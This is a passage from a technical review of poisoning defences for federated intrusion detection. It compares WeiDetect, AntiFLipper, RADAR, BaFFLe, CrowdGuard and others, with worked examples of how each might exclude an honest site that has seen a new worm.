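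| Method | No attackers | 40% of sites flip labels |
|---|---|---|
| FedSecure | 0.842 | 0.702 |
| Krum | 0.642 | 0.431 |
| FedProx | 0.805 | 0.351 |

Alkazaz also removed each part of the method in turn. Without attackers, the weights alone scored 0.848, the filter alone 0.761 and plain averaging 0.743, so nearly all the improvement came from giving typical sites more influence. With 30 per cent of sites malicious, the weights alone scored 0.512, the filter alone 0.683 and the two together 0.752, so the filter helped under attack.

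Some of the figures conflict. Alkazaz reports an F1 score of 0.80 for Krum at $\alpha = 0.1$ with 30 per cent of sites malicious, but only 0.642 at the same $\alpha$ without attackers. Alkazaz also says the results are averages over five random seeds, but elsewhere leaves a systematic test with several seeds to future work.

*FedSecure* reports neither the rejection rate for honest sites nor the recall for each class. Alkazaz acknowledges that the filter could wrongly discard "genuinely benign but atypical behaviour". Completely missing one of the 34 classes in CIC-IoT2023 would lower a class-averaged F1 score by at most 0.03.

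## WeiDetect: scoring each site's model on data the server holds

Clustering groups similar updates but doesn't identify which group contains the attackers. A server that holds some labelled traffic can instead test each site's model on it and see what the model gets wrong. *WeiDetect* (Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues, 2025) is a defence of this kind for network intrusion detection. Its server keeps a validation set of labelled records that it uses only for testing, whereas Cao and colleagues train on their root set to get a reference update.

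### How the server ranks the models

In each round, the server does the following.

1. It tests site $i$'s model on the validation set and records the F1 score, $V_i$.
2. It fits a Weibull distribution to all the scores. Engineers often use this distribution to model how long parts last. It has a shape $\beta$ and a scale $\lambda$, and the server picks the values that make the observed scores most likely.
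3. It computes the probability that a score drawn from this distribution would be no higher than $V_i$:

$$F(V_i) = 1 - e^{-(V_i/\lambda)^{\beta}} .$$

4. It averages the $\mathcal{T}$ models with the highest $F$, giving them equal weights, and discards the others.

Suppose that of six sites, four are ordinary, one is an attacker that has poisoned a single class, and one is honest but has unusual data. The best fit to the scores below is $\beta \approx 23.5$ and $\lambda \approx 0.872$.

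| Site | F1 score | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Attacker | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Honest, unusual data | 0.76 | 0.04 |

If $\mathcal{T} = 5$, the server discards the honest site with unusual data and keeps the attacker. If $\mathcal{T} = 4$, it discards both.

The Weibull distribution doesn't affect this choice. $F$ rises whenever $V$ rises, so the models with the highest $F$ are always those with the highest F1 scores. The fit would matter if the server applied a fixed cut-off to $F$. A cut-off of 0.05, for example, would remove only the honest site. Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe their method as removing outliers, but their algorithm keeps the top $\mathcal{T}$, and they don't give the value of $\mathcal{T}$.

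This makes WeiDetect very similar to an older defence, loss function-based rejection, which removes a fixed number of models with the highest error on the server's validation data. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found that defence strong in *FedVal*, but objected that it requires the operator to know how many attackers there are.

### Where the gains arise

Sameera K. M. and colleagues used two public datasets. CIC-Darknet2020 has 141,530 records in four classes, none of them attacks. The classes show whether traffic used the Tor anonymity network or a virtual private network. They also took about 1.35 million records of eight kinds of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with no class for normal traffic. So neither test measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless traffic.

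The WeiDetect experiments divided each dataset unevenly among 20 sites ($\alpha = 0.4$) and made three of the sites (15 per cent) malicious. The attackers either altered the features or flipped the labels of 10 to 50 per cent of their records in one or three target classes. The experiments compared WeiDetect with Krum, multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME.

These are the F1 scores, in per cent, when the attackers poisoned half of their records in one class. The altered features come from one of the three methods the researchers tried.

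| Dataset and attack | Krum | Multi-Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLAME | WeiDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020, altered features | 75.3 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 88.1 |
| CIC-Darknet2020, flipped labels | 76.3 | 76.7 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 88.7 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, altered features | 92.6 | 92.7 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, flipped labels | 93.3 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

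The paper's headline gains, up to 70 per cent in recall on the target class and 1 to 14 per cent in F1, come mostly from CIC-Darknet2020. When the attackers altered a tenth of their records in one class, recall on that class fell from 76.1 to 3.6 per cent under plain averaging, which has no defence, but was 71 percentage points higher under WeiDetect, at 74.6 per cent. When the attackers flipped half the labels, recall on the target class fell to zero under every other method compared but stayed at about 73 per cent under WeiDetect.

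On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect's F1 score was at most about one point above the best rival's, and sometimes below it. Against one type of feature-altering attack, for example, multi-Krum scored about 93.9 at every level of poisoning, while WeiDetect scored 93.3 to 93.5. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report that WeiDetect still did better on the class under attack, with recall above 90 per cent when the attackers altered the features of one class.

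### Honest models that score badly

The only results without attackers are for plain averaging, which had an F1 score of 89.8 per cent on CIC-Darknet2020 and 94.2 per cent on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so how WeiDetect affects a federation of honest sites is unknown. If an operator set $\mathcal{T}$ to 17 to exclude the three attackers, the server would keep discarding three models a round after the attackers left, an honest rejection rate of 15 per cent.

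WeiDetect excludes some honest sites by design. Sameera K. M. and colleagues want to remove "low-quality" models as well as malicious ones, and they explain that a site with too few records of some classes can produce a low-quality model. Many atypical sites fit that description. In a plot from the middle of training, low-quality and malicious models look much alike. By the last rounds the two kinds had separated, and sites whose models had been weak early on were contributing. The paper gives no count of the honest models the server discarded during training.

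With flipped labels in one class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, WeiDetect scored between 94.3 and 95.9, which is higher than plain averaging scored with no attack. Discarding weak models might have raised the score, but FLAME also beat that baseline at every level of poisoning, so the cause may be ordinary variation between runs.

### A family that the validation set lacks

A validation set can only reward a model for what it contains. Suppose a site has trained on a new malware family that makes up a share $q$ of the validation set. Its model scores $g$ higher than an ordinary model on that family and $d$ lower on everything else, because local training has pulled it towards the site's own data. If the total score is an average weighted by records, the site comes out ahead only when

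$$q\,g > (1-q)\,d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{d}{g+d} .$$

When the set has no records of the family, $q$ is 0 and the site's model scores lower whenever $d$ is above zero. With $g = 0.9$ and $d = 0.04$, the family has to make up more than 4.3 per cent of the set for the model to score higher, so a handful of records in a large set would not be enough.

Lakas and Ferrag (2026), in *VARS-FL*, used a server-held validation set on the industrial traffic of Edge-IIoTset. They had 100 honest sites and no attackers, and wanted to choose the ten most useful sites for each round. A site's credit is the amount by which its model lowers the validation loss $L$ of the previous shared model:

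$$\delta_i = \max\bigl(0,\; L(w^{t}) - L(w_i^{t+1})\bigr).$$

A model that raises the loss gets no credit. After 15 rounds of random selection, the server fills seven of the ten places with the sites that have the best records and draws the other three at random. A site that never earns credit can then enter only through the three random places, so its chance of selection is about 3 per cent per round, compared with 10 per cent if the server filled all ten places at random.

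When the set covered all 15 classes, the method achieved a macro-F1 of 0.642, compared with 0.557 under random selection. Lakas and Ferrag compared a set of 110,407 records that kept the dataset's proportions with one that had equal numbers from each class. The equal set had only 2,250 records, because the rarest attack limited it to 150 per class. In the proportional set, those 150 records are 0.14 per cent of the total. By the formula above, a model that detected this attack perfectly, when the other models missed it entirely, could lose only 0.14 percentage points on the other classes before its score fell below theirs, compared with about 7 points in the equal set.

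Valadi and colleagues go further and score each class separately. Let $L_{k,i}$ be the loss of site $i$'s model on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ the average of this loss over the sites, and $\bar L$ the average loss over the whole validation set. The site's weight in the average is proportional to

$$S_i = \sum_k \left[ \max\!\left(1, \Bigl(\tfrac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\Bigr)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,i})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C s_1 \right],$$

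where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ measures how widely the losses on the class vary, and $s_1$, $s_2$ and $C$ are settings. A site gains weight for doing better than the others on a class, and gains more if the federation as a whole does badly on it. The only site that knows a class therefore gets extra influence, the opposite of what Krum would give it. In the paper's tests, accuracy on under-represented labels rose from 32 to 53 per cent. The tests used images and census records, not network traffic, and the sum has no term for a class that is missing from the validation set.

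*Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) comes closest to testing a gap in the server's data, because it left one honest site's data out of the validation set. Its server measures errors and also examines counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would make a model change its answer. Counterfactuals depend less on what the validation set contains. In preliminary results, the omitted site's scores overlapped with those of the other honest sites and were clearly separate from the attackers'. But leaving out one site's data is a milder test than leaving out a whole class of attack.

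Sameera K. M. and colleagues varied only the size of WeiDetect's validation set. On CIC-Darknet2020, WeiDetect needed between 10 and 60 per cent of the records to beat rival methods, depending on the attack. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it needed at least 90 per cent. They did not report a test in which they removed one class from the validation set and tracked how a site holding that class fared.

### Who could supply the missing records

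Lakas and Ferrag expect an operator to collect validation data in a controlled setting. As with the oilfield root set, this works only for known attacks. For a new family, somebody first has to capture a sample, identify it and pass it on. Until then, the only labelled records are at the infected site. None of these papers measures how long these steps would take, but the validation set will always lack a new family while only one site has data on it that could help the others.

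WeiDetect's method of building the set would add to the delay, because it admits only records that a model already classifies correctly with a probability above 0.9. Records of an unfamiliar attack would fail this test until a model had learned to recognise them, and by then the federation would need the infected site's update much less.

The infected site could speed this up by giving the server a few of its records. Valadi and colleagues found that ten validation examples per class could be enough for their defence, so the loss of privacy might be small. Someone would still have to check the labels independently, or an attacker could pass off harmless records as a new family. Alternatively, the sites could keep their records and test one another's models.

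### AntiFLipper and the label mix

A site can test the shared model on its own records and report the accuracy, so the server doesn't need to hold any data. Low accuracy could come from flipped labels or from honest traffic that is hard for the model to classify. *AntiFLipper* tries to tell these apart by calculating the accuracy expected for the site's mix of labels.

Each site $j$ reports how many records it has of every class $k$, written $n_{jk}$, and how many of them the shared model gets right, written $c_{jk}$. From these counts the server estimates the model's accuracy on each class, with each site's trust $\tau_i$ as a weight:

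$$\hat A_k = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i\, c_{ik}}{\sum_i \tau_i\, n_{ik}} .$$

Let $p_j(k)$ be the share of class $k$ in site $j$'s data. The residual $r_j$ is the overall accuracy $a_j$ that the site reports, less the accuracy that its label mix predicts:

$$r_j = a_j - \sum_k p_j(k)\,\hat A_k .$$

Sites with a residual below the average lose trust, and the loss grows with the square of the gap. The server also compares the direction of each site's change to the model's last layer with the median change. It excludes a site after six warnings from the two checks, and never excludes more than 40 per cent of sites.

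In a test on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest sites and very uneven data ($\alpha = 0.1$), the server excluded 18.3 sites on average when it used the unadjusted accuracy, and the model's accuracy fell to 16.3 per cent. When the server used the residual, it excluded none, and the model's accuracy was 54.3 per cent. This was a little below the 57.6 per cent of plain averaging because the trust weights still favoured some sites over others.

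If no other site holds a class, $\hat A_k$ is the site's own accuracy on it. The class then adds the same amount to $a_j$ and to the prediction, so the site isn't penalised. The exception is a site whose trust has already fallen to zero. Its counts have no weight, so the server has no accuracy estimate for the class and leaves it out of the prediction, but the site's errors on the class still lower $a_j$. For example, if half of the site's records are of a class that the model always gets wrong, and the model is 95 per cent accurate on the rest, the site reports 47.5 per cent while the server predicts 95.

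The cancellation also requires the new family to have its own label. Suppose a detector only separates malware from harmless traffic. It classifies 95 per cent of familiar records correctly but labels a new worm as harmless, and that worm accounts for a fifth of the records at one site.

| What the site does | Reported accuracy | Residual, worm has its own class | Residual, only "malware" and "harmless" |
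|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the worm correctly | 76% | 0 | Down to −19 points |
| Labels the worm as harmless | 96% | About +1 point | About +1 point |

With only two classes, the server predicts that the model will do about as well on this site's malware as on everyone else's, so the honest site's poor report looks like label flipping. The attacker's false labels agree with what the model already predicts, so its report looks excellent. With 20 sites, each starts with a trust of 0.05, and a residual 0.19 below the average lowers that trust by about 0.0036 per round. The honest site's trust would fall to zero after about 14 rounds unless the model learned to detect the worm before then. *AntiFLipper* states that a flipped label produces a negative residual only if the model can already predict the true label.

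### False reports

A malicious site can train on flipped labels but report the model's accuracy on the true labels. With moderately uneven data ($\alpha = 1$) and 40 per cent of sites malicious, *AntiFLipper* still caught every such site. The residual alone caught 62 per cent of them, and the check on the last layer caught the rest.

With very uneven data, false reports defeated both checks. Over three runs, the server found one of 24 attackers, and accuracy was 43.1 per cent, about the same as the 43.8 per cent for undefended averaging. When the attackers reported honestly under the same conditions, the server found 23 of the 24. The checks failed for two reasons. First, honest updates already point in so many directions that a malicious one doesn't stand out. Second, each class is concentrated at a few sites, so when most of those sites are malicious, $\hat A_k$ consists largely of their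 reports.

*AntiFLipper* suggests leaving a site's own report out of the estimate used to judge it. That would stop attackers from influencing the estimate they are judged against, but a site with a rare threat would lose its protection. If no other site has the class, the server would have nothing to compare the site's accuracy with, and would have to either ignore the class or trust the site's report.

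The counts also reduce privacy, because the server can learn from them what has attacked each site. The server needs only the totals for each class, so the sites could add up their counts under encryption and compute their own residuals. *AntiFLipper* proposes this but does not implement it.

### An attacker's own accuracy, and the inside of its model

Testing on shared data avoids false accuracy reports, because the server measures accuracy itself. In *BRFID*, three sites each trained a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote, on part of the CICIDS2017 traffic dataset, and the server pooled all 300 trees. When one site flipped 60 per cent of its labels, the pooled detector was unaffected, because the 200 trees from the honest sites outvoted the other 100. But the malicious site's model fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent accuracy on a shared test set, which would have exposed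 the site.

The warning is much weaker when the attacker flips fewer labels. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, the model's accuracy was 97.65 per cent, and with 20 per cent flipped it was 99.82 per cent, only 0.14 points below normal. An attacker that relabelled only one rare attack type, making up a thousandth of the test records, would lower its model's accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. *BRFID* reports a single run and did not build a detector from this signal. It also gave every site at least 10 per cent attack traffic and a share of each attack type, so it can't show how far the accuracy of an honest but specialised site would fall on the same test.

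In *PenTiDef*, Phan, Nghi and colleagues (2026) check the models without test data. They compress the second-to-last layer of each site's model with an autoencoder, then use centred kernel alignment to measure its similarity to the same layer of the previous shared model. They split the sites' scores into two groups with K-means clustering and average the models in the larger group.

The WeiDetect experiments used CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and Edge-IIoTset with 20 sites, up to eight of them malicious. With evenly divided data and eight attackers, most honest sites had a similarity above 0.8 and most attackers were below 0.6. With uneven data, the honest sites' scores dropped by about 0.1, which narrowed the gap. Under broad attacks on uneven data, the detector scored 0.88 to 0.95 with the defence and 0.36 to 0.51 without it.

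These scores measure the finished detector's performance but not how often honest sites landed in the smaller group. When K-means is set to two groups, the smaller one can consist entirely of honest sites. Suppose 19 of 20 honest sites have similarities between 0.78 and 0.86. If the last has 0.60 because it has learned something new, K-means puts it in a group by itself and its update is discarded. If all 20 are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, the split falls near the middle and can remove nearly half of them. Phan and colleagues tested only detectors that separate attacks from harmless traffic, and they leave distinguishing types of attack to future work.

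## RADAR: letting sites judge each other's models

A server cannot reward a model for recognising an attack that is missing from the server's validation set. The sites together hold far more varied traffic than the server does, so they could test the models instead. *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection* (Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues, 2023) proposed cross-evaluation, in which every site scores every other site's model on its own data. The group developed this idea into RADAR, a defence it presented in 2024. *Apprentissage fédéré cherche modèles de qualité, bonne réputation exigée*, by Busnel, Lavaur and colleagues, then summarised the design and its results in French.

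RADAR's scores are meant to show when a model that differs greatly from the others still works well on some site's traffic. Unlike FLAME, RADAR doesn't assume that honest models resemble each other, and unlike FoolsGold, it doesn't assume that similar models come from colluders.

### Scores, groups and reputations

One round works as follows.

1. Each site trains the model it received and sends the result to the server.
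2. The server sends all the models to every site. Site $i$ tests site $j$'s model on its own evaluation data and reports a score $M_{ij}$, such as accuracy.
3. Row $i$ of the matrix $M$ holds site $i$'s opinion of every model. The server puts sites with similar rows into the same group. It starts with one group per site and keeps merging the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a threshold.
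4. Column $j$ holds the scores that site $j$'s model received. The server turns these scores, together with those from earlier rounds, into a reputation.
5. Within each group, the server averages the members' models, using their reputations as weights. Only that group receives the result.

The server compares rows by cosine similarity. It sets the threshold from the initial mean distance between groups, so nobody has to choose the number of groups in advance.

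Suppose that A, B and C are offices and P is an industrial plant. One kind of attack makes up a tenth of each office's records. C is malicious and labels those records as harmless. The sites report these scores:

| Judge | A's model | B's model | C's model | P's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| P | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

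Sites A and B give C's model a low score because it misses the attack. C also gives their models low scores, because their correct predictions don't match C's false labels.

If distance is one minus cosine similarity, the rows of A and B are almost identical, C's row is about 0.003 from theirs, and P's row is about 0.11 from each office's row. The mean distance over all six pairs is 0.055. With that as the threshold, the server merges A and B, adds C, and stops. The plant gets its own model, but C stays grouped with the two honest offices.

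Reputation then has to limit C's influence. RADAR computes it with a multivalued Dirichlet distribution. Systems of this type usually sort ratings into levels and count how many fall into each. As a simplified version, let the levels be poor, fair and good, with values $v_l$ of 0, 0.5 and 1. If site $j$'s model has $r_{jl}$ ratings at level $l$, its reputation is

$$R_j = \frac{\tfrac12 + \sum_l v_l\, r_{jl}}{1 + \sum_l r_{jl}} ,$$

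which is 0.5 for a model without ratings. Count 0.98 as good and 0.90 as poor, and ignore the scores that sites give themselves. RADAR also gives less weight to a judge whose scores differ from those of its group, so let C's ratings count half.

A and B then each have one good rating and half a poor one, for a reputation of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. C has two poor ratings, for a reputation of $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$. Weighted by reputation, A and B each contribute 44 per cent of the group's model and C contributes 12 per cent.

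Older ratings lose weight exponentially. If they lose half their weight each round, C's share in the example settles at about 7 per cent. One honest round with two good ratings would then raise C's reputation from 0.1 to 0.5. Busnel and colleagues plotted the sites' weights in a group of two attackers and three honest sites. Attackers that stopped falsifying their labels in round 3 regained their weight gradually, while attackers that started honestly and then falsified more and more labels lost it quickly.

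This forgiveness also keeps honest sites from being permanently excluded by mistake. *PoCQ* (2026), a reputation scheme designed for healthcare, objects to defences that remove a site for good on statistical evidence. If that evidence is misleading, the federation permanently loses an honest site's data.

### Results on four intrusion datasets

The 2023 proposal included a small test of the grouping alone. Lavaur and colleagues divided ten sites among four traffic datasets with the same features and trained autoencoders for ten rounds. They compared the groups with the true datasets using the Rand index, the share of site pairs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. The groups matched the datasets well, though the match fluctuated somewhat from round to round. The researchers attributed the fluctuation to one group that stayed mixed, because sites in the same group did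 not yet share a model.

The tests of the complete system used versions of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Bot-IoT, ToN_IoT and UNSW-NB15 that the University of Queensland had converted to a common set of features. Each group of sites got its data from a different dataset, and the detector was a neural network with two hidden layers. Attackers falsified labels either in a single class (a targeted attack) or evenly across the classes (an untargeted one).

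Busnel and colleagues compared RADAR with FoolsGold, plain averaging over all sites, and plain averaging within ideal groups, one for each dataset. In this table, the first number is mean accuracy and the second is attack success, both in per cent. For targeted attacks, attack success is the share of the affected class that the detector misses, so it can be above zero even without an attacker.

| Attackers | RADAR | FoolsGold | Plain averaging | Averaging in ideal groups |
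|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.07 / 0.00 | 55.04 / 5.17 | 79.49 / 5.10 | 99.24 / 0.09 |
| One, targeted | 99.06 / 0.00 | 60.51 / 93.82 | 77.38 / 6.73 | 99.22 / 0.45 |
| Colluding minority, targeted | 98.96 / 0.00 | 54.64 / 2.97 | 78.48 / 9.99 | 98.33 / 53.40 |
| Colluding majority, targeted | 98.28 / 73.39 | 85.10 / 8.10 | 79.40 / 17.65 | 98.22 / 59.36 |
| One, untargeted | 98.96 / 0.08 | 49.56 / 99.89 | 78.38 / 54.70 | 99.22 / 0.12 |
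| Colluding minority, untargeted | 98.98 / 0.10 | 49.67 / 0.04 | 72.47 / 44.53 | 97.69 / 6.26 |
| Colluding majority, untargeted | 98.96 / 0.08 | 69.09 / 38.98 | 81.87 / 59.49 | 75.66 / 94.36 |

Without attackers, RADAR was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than plain averaging. Averaging within ideal groups did slightly better than RADAR, so the gain came from giving each kind of network its own model, not from reputation. FoolsGold treated sites from the same dataset as colluders and penalised them, which explains its accuracy of 55.04 per cent.

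A lone targeted attacker succeeded 93.82 per cent of the time against FoolsGold. Because it had no accomplice, the attacker became the main source of the shared model, as in the earlier example of six offices and three plants. RADAR reduced the success rate to zero, though even equal weights within an ideal group reduced it to 0.45 per cent, because the honest neighbours diluted the poisoned model.

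When a minority of a group colluded, equal weights let 53.40 per cent of the targeted class through, while RADAR's reputation weights let none through. Grouping can't separate these attackers from the rest of the group, because falsifying one class changes a site's scores too little.

When a majority of sites colluded, weighting sites by reputation made the result worse. RADAR missed 73.39 per cent of the targeted class, compared with 59.36 per cent for equal weights. If B in the example joins C's attack, B and C rate each other's models as good and A's as poor. A now disagrees with the majority, so its ratings get half weight. A's share of the model falls to 12 per cent, compared with a third under equal weights.

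FoolsGold did best against that majority, at 8.10 per cent, close to its 5.17 per cent without an attack. Its overall accuracy also rose, from 55.04 to 85.10 per cent. The colluders may have resembled each other so closely that honest sites looked distinct and recovered their weight. But a colluding minority brought no such improvement, so this can't be the whole explanation.

RADAR's failure barely showed in mean accuracy, which was still 98.28 per cent when the poisoned group's detector missed nearly three quarters of the class under attack.

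Untargeted attackers were less successful because their false labels changed how they rated every model. RADAR therefore put them in a separate group, where they could harm only themselves. Even when they were in the majority, they had almost no effect. Equal weights failed in the ideal groups because those groups were based on the datasets and so included the attackers.

The attack success figures probably cover only the group under attack. For untargeted attacks, Busnel and colleagues define attack success as one minus accuracy, but the figures don't match the mean error. Without attackers, plain averaging has an attack success of 33.30 and a mean accuracy of 79.49, which is an error of 20.51. FoolsGold has an attack success of 0.39 and a mean error of about 45. Its single model must have suited the group under attack and failed on much of the other traffic, so its low attack success does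 not mean that it protected the whole federation.

The set-up favours RADAR, because groups drawn from different test networks may be unusually easy to tell apart. The comparison also leaves out sites that train alone. Averaging models within ideal groups reaches 99.24 per cent with no exchange between datasets, and a site with plenty of records might come close on its own.

The severity of the attacks could also depend on the training settings. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) later found in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* that the effect of flipped labels ranges from severe to slight, depending on the dataset and settings such as the learning rate.

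### The only site that has met a worm

Now suppose C is honest, and a tenth of its traffic comes from a new worm that no other site has seen. The other offices' models miss the worm, so C scores them at 0.90 and its own at 0.98, which gives it the same row as the attacker's.

The column differs because A and B have no worm records. C's model does as well on their data as an ordinary office's, so they score it at 0.98. C joins their group with two good ratings and a reputation of 0.83, while A and B stay at 0.6. C therefore supplies 41 per cent of the group's model, more than the third it would supply in a plain average, and the other offices learn about the worm.

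RADAR reaches the right result here without detecting that C's model has learned to recognise the worm. A and B would give the model the same scores if it had never been trained on the worm. C does well only because that training did not make its model perform worse on their traffic. If the training had also caused false alarms on their harmless traffic and lowered the scores to 0.90, the whole office part of the matrix would match the attacker's, and C's share would drop to 12 per cent.

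An attacker who labels the worm harmless to hide it is even harder to detect, as in the two-class example for *AntiFLipper*. C would agree with the other offices' models and score everyone at 0.98, so all three offices would get equal weight. Peer scores expose false labels only for attacks in the peers' own data.

The different scoring method in *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare* (2025) has the same problem. Each site measures how much its own predictions improve when it adds a peer's model, so an office without worm records would measure no improvement from C's knowledge of worms.

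The grouping can also isolate C. If the plant leaves the federation, the mean distance between the three remaining rows falls to about 0.0006. C is about 0.0009 from the other two offices, so a threshold equal to the mean leaves it in a group of its own. This happens in any federation where all sites but one agree. If $n-1$ sites have identical rows and the last is at distance $D$ from them, the mean over all pairs is

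$$\frac{(n-1)\,D}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{2D}{n} ,$$

which is less than $D$ whenever there are at least three sites. The real threshold is only based on the mean, and a higher one would be more tolerant. But Busnel and colleagues chose the cosine because it emphasises differences of opinion, and they note that a difference over one model can be enough to separate two sites.

In a group of one, C keeps a model that detects the worm. This is better for C than a defence that discards its update and sends back a detector built without it. However, A and B learn nothing about the worm, and C no longer benefits from what they know. If RADAR had put CELEST's two universities in separate groups, each would have had only its local model.

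Larger groups are cut off from each other in the same way. If a plant is the first to encounter malware that also threatens offices, nothing it learns reaches the offices, however good its reputation among the plants.

Neither account of RADAR reports a test with an attack that only one site knows. Busnel and colleagues say the full 2024 paper also separates the effects of grouping from those of reputation and varies the share of poisoned data, but they don't mention such a test. The abstract of Lavaur's thesis, in *PhD Defense of Léo LAVAUR* (2024), a notice from his research team SOTERN, doesn't mention one either. It says the thesis covers data quality in mixed federations, some kinds of poisoning, and evaluation methods. Such a test would have to record which group the site joins as well as its weight, because a high weight doesn't help other sites if the site is alone in its group.

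### Cost, exposure and dishonest scores

With $n$ sites, the server has to send each site every model but its own, which makes $n(n-1)$ deliveries per round, or 90 for ten sites and 9,900 for a hundred. For a hundred sites, the small oilfield detector, which takes up about 9 kilobytes, would require sending only about 92 megabytes per round, but a 10-megabyte image model would require 99 gigabytes.

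Busnel and colleagues consider the overhead acceptable for a federation of a few well-equipped organisations. Lavaur and colleagues had already acknowledged that cross-evaluation would not scale to detectors on individual computers. For that setting, they suggested that the server compare the updates directly using principal component analysis, but they had not yet built or tested this. Sites would no longer have to score each other's models, but the server would again have to judge updates only by their similarity.

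Every site also sees every other site's model, which can reveal the attacks its owner has faced, as updates did in the oilfield study. To protect the models, Busnel and colleagues propose either differential privacy or secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. An enclave suits a site with rare threats better, because differential privacy adds noise that tends to reduce accuracy most on rare classes.

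Sites may also lie about their scores, for instance to promote an accomplice or discredit an honest rival, so RADAR gives less weight to scores from sites that disagree with their group. In the worm example, this penalises C, which correctly gives its neighbours low scores because their models miss the worm.

An attacker could also use false scores to choose its group. RADAR isolates untargeted attackers because their rows of scores look odd, but each site reports its own scores. An attacker that submitted an ordinary office's scores could be grouped with the offices, leaving only reputation to protect them. The published scenarios vary how and when attackers falsify their data, but do not include attackers that invent scores.

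### Votes instead of reputations

Other designs ask the sites for votes, and some need far fewer tests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, had the server average small batches of updates and send each average to a few sites, never to one that had contributed to it. The sites report for each class whether the model classifies it correctly. A yes-or-no answer prevents a malicious judge from inflating a model's weight with a huge score. If $r \ge 1$ of $e$ judges complain, the server multiplies the average's weight by

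$$c = \max\left(0,\; v\left[1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right]\right),$$

with $v = 0.5$. With three judges, one complaint halves the weight and two remove it. In one setting, 50 sites contributed to ten averages and three judges tested each one, which took 30 deliveries.

When sites hold different classes, the server sends each average only to judges with enough examples of the relevant classes. Zhao and colleagues assume that several sites hold each class, and the method fails if only one does. The server forms as many averages as the rarest class has holders, so a single holder means a single average containing every site's updates. Sites cannot judge an average that includes their own updates, so no site with examples of that class can test it. The experiments included KDD Cup 99, an old intrusion benchmark, but the assumption excludes the case where only one site has seen a rare threat.

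In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), sites judge only the combined model, so the server can add up the updates under encryption and no site sees another's update. Ten randomly chosen sites compare the model's errors on each class with those of recently accepted versions. If enough of them find the change unusual, the server discards the whole round.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with a history of 20 rounds, the sites caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models. A server judging alone on its own data wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent. The judges had no examples of the backdoor but noticed its side effects on other images, which suggests that peers can sometimes catch an attack on inputs they have never seen. However, the attack replaced the whole shared model, so its side effects may have been larger than those of a subtle change to how the model handles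 one malware family.

Andreina and colleagues warn that a simple majority vote can't work when sites hold different data, because some honest judges will be wrong. In their tests against an attacker who knew the defence, up to half of the judges missed the attack. They estimate that a panel of ten can then tolerate three malicious judges.

BaFFLe checks for unusual change in either direction. If several judges had records of a new worm and the model suddenly learned to detect it, the sharp improvement could lead them to reject the round. Because the usual quorum was five votes, a single judge with such records could neither cause that rejection nor stop an attacker from hiding the worm.

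In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), sites inspect individual models inside secure enclaves. Each site runs its own records through the models and compares the outputs of every internal layer with those of the previous shared model. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to change some of these outputs even if the final answers on ordinary records stay the same. Each site then repeatedly splits the models into two clusters and rejects the smaller one, until statistical tests show nothing suspicious. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on average.

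In many tests on images, RADAR identified every poisoned model and kept every honest one, including when sites held different classes. This is better evidence than most defences offer that it can keep honest but unusual sites. But if every site differs from the rest, none stands out. A harder test would be a federation in which one site has met a new worm and the others have similar traffic, because the honest exception could form the smaller cluster.

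The enclaves keep the models secret but can't guarantee honest votes, since a malicious site can feed false records to its own enclave. The server therefore clusters the votes too, discards the smaller cluster and takes a majority vote among the rest. Rieger and colleagues added this step because, if 49 per cent of the sites are malicious, one mistaken honest vote can be enough for a plain majority to admit a poisoned model. But if an attacker poisons a model to hide a worm that only one honest site has seen, that site may be the only one to vote against the model, and the server would discard its vote.

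## pFL-IDS: giving each site its own detector

RADAR trains one model per group of sites, while personalised federated learning gives each site its own model, fitted to that site's data with help from the other sites. Wrongly excluding an honest site from the shared model then does less harm, because the site can still keep its own model.

### Ditto and the pull towards the shared model

Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, argued that personalisation can serve robustness and fairness together. They measured robustness by average accuracy at honest sites after an attack, and fairness by how similar accuracy was across sites. With a single model, these aims conflict. Robust rules may filter out rare but informative updates, while fair methods give more weight to sites where the model does badly, which can include attackers. On pictures of clothing, when a fifth of the sites trained on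 random labels, a fair method's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 75.1 per cent, while that of plain averaging fell from 91.1 to 89.7 per cent.

In Ditto, each site helps to train the shared model $w$ as usual. It also trains a personal model $v_i$, which never leaves the site, to minimise

$$L_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_i - w^*\rVert^2 ,$$

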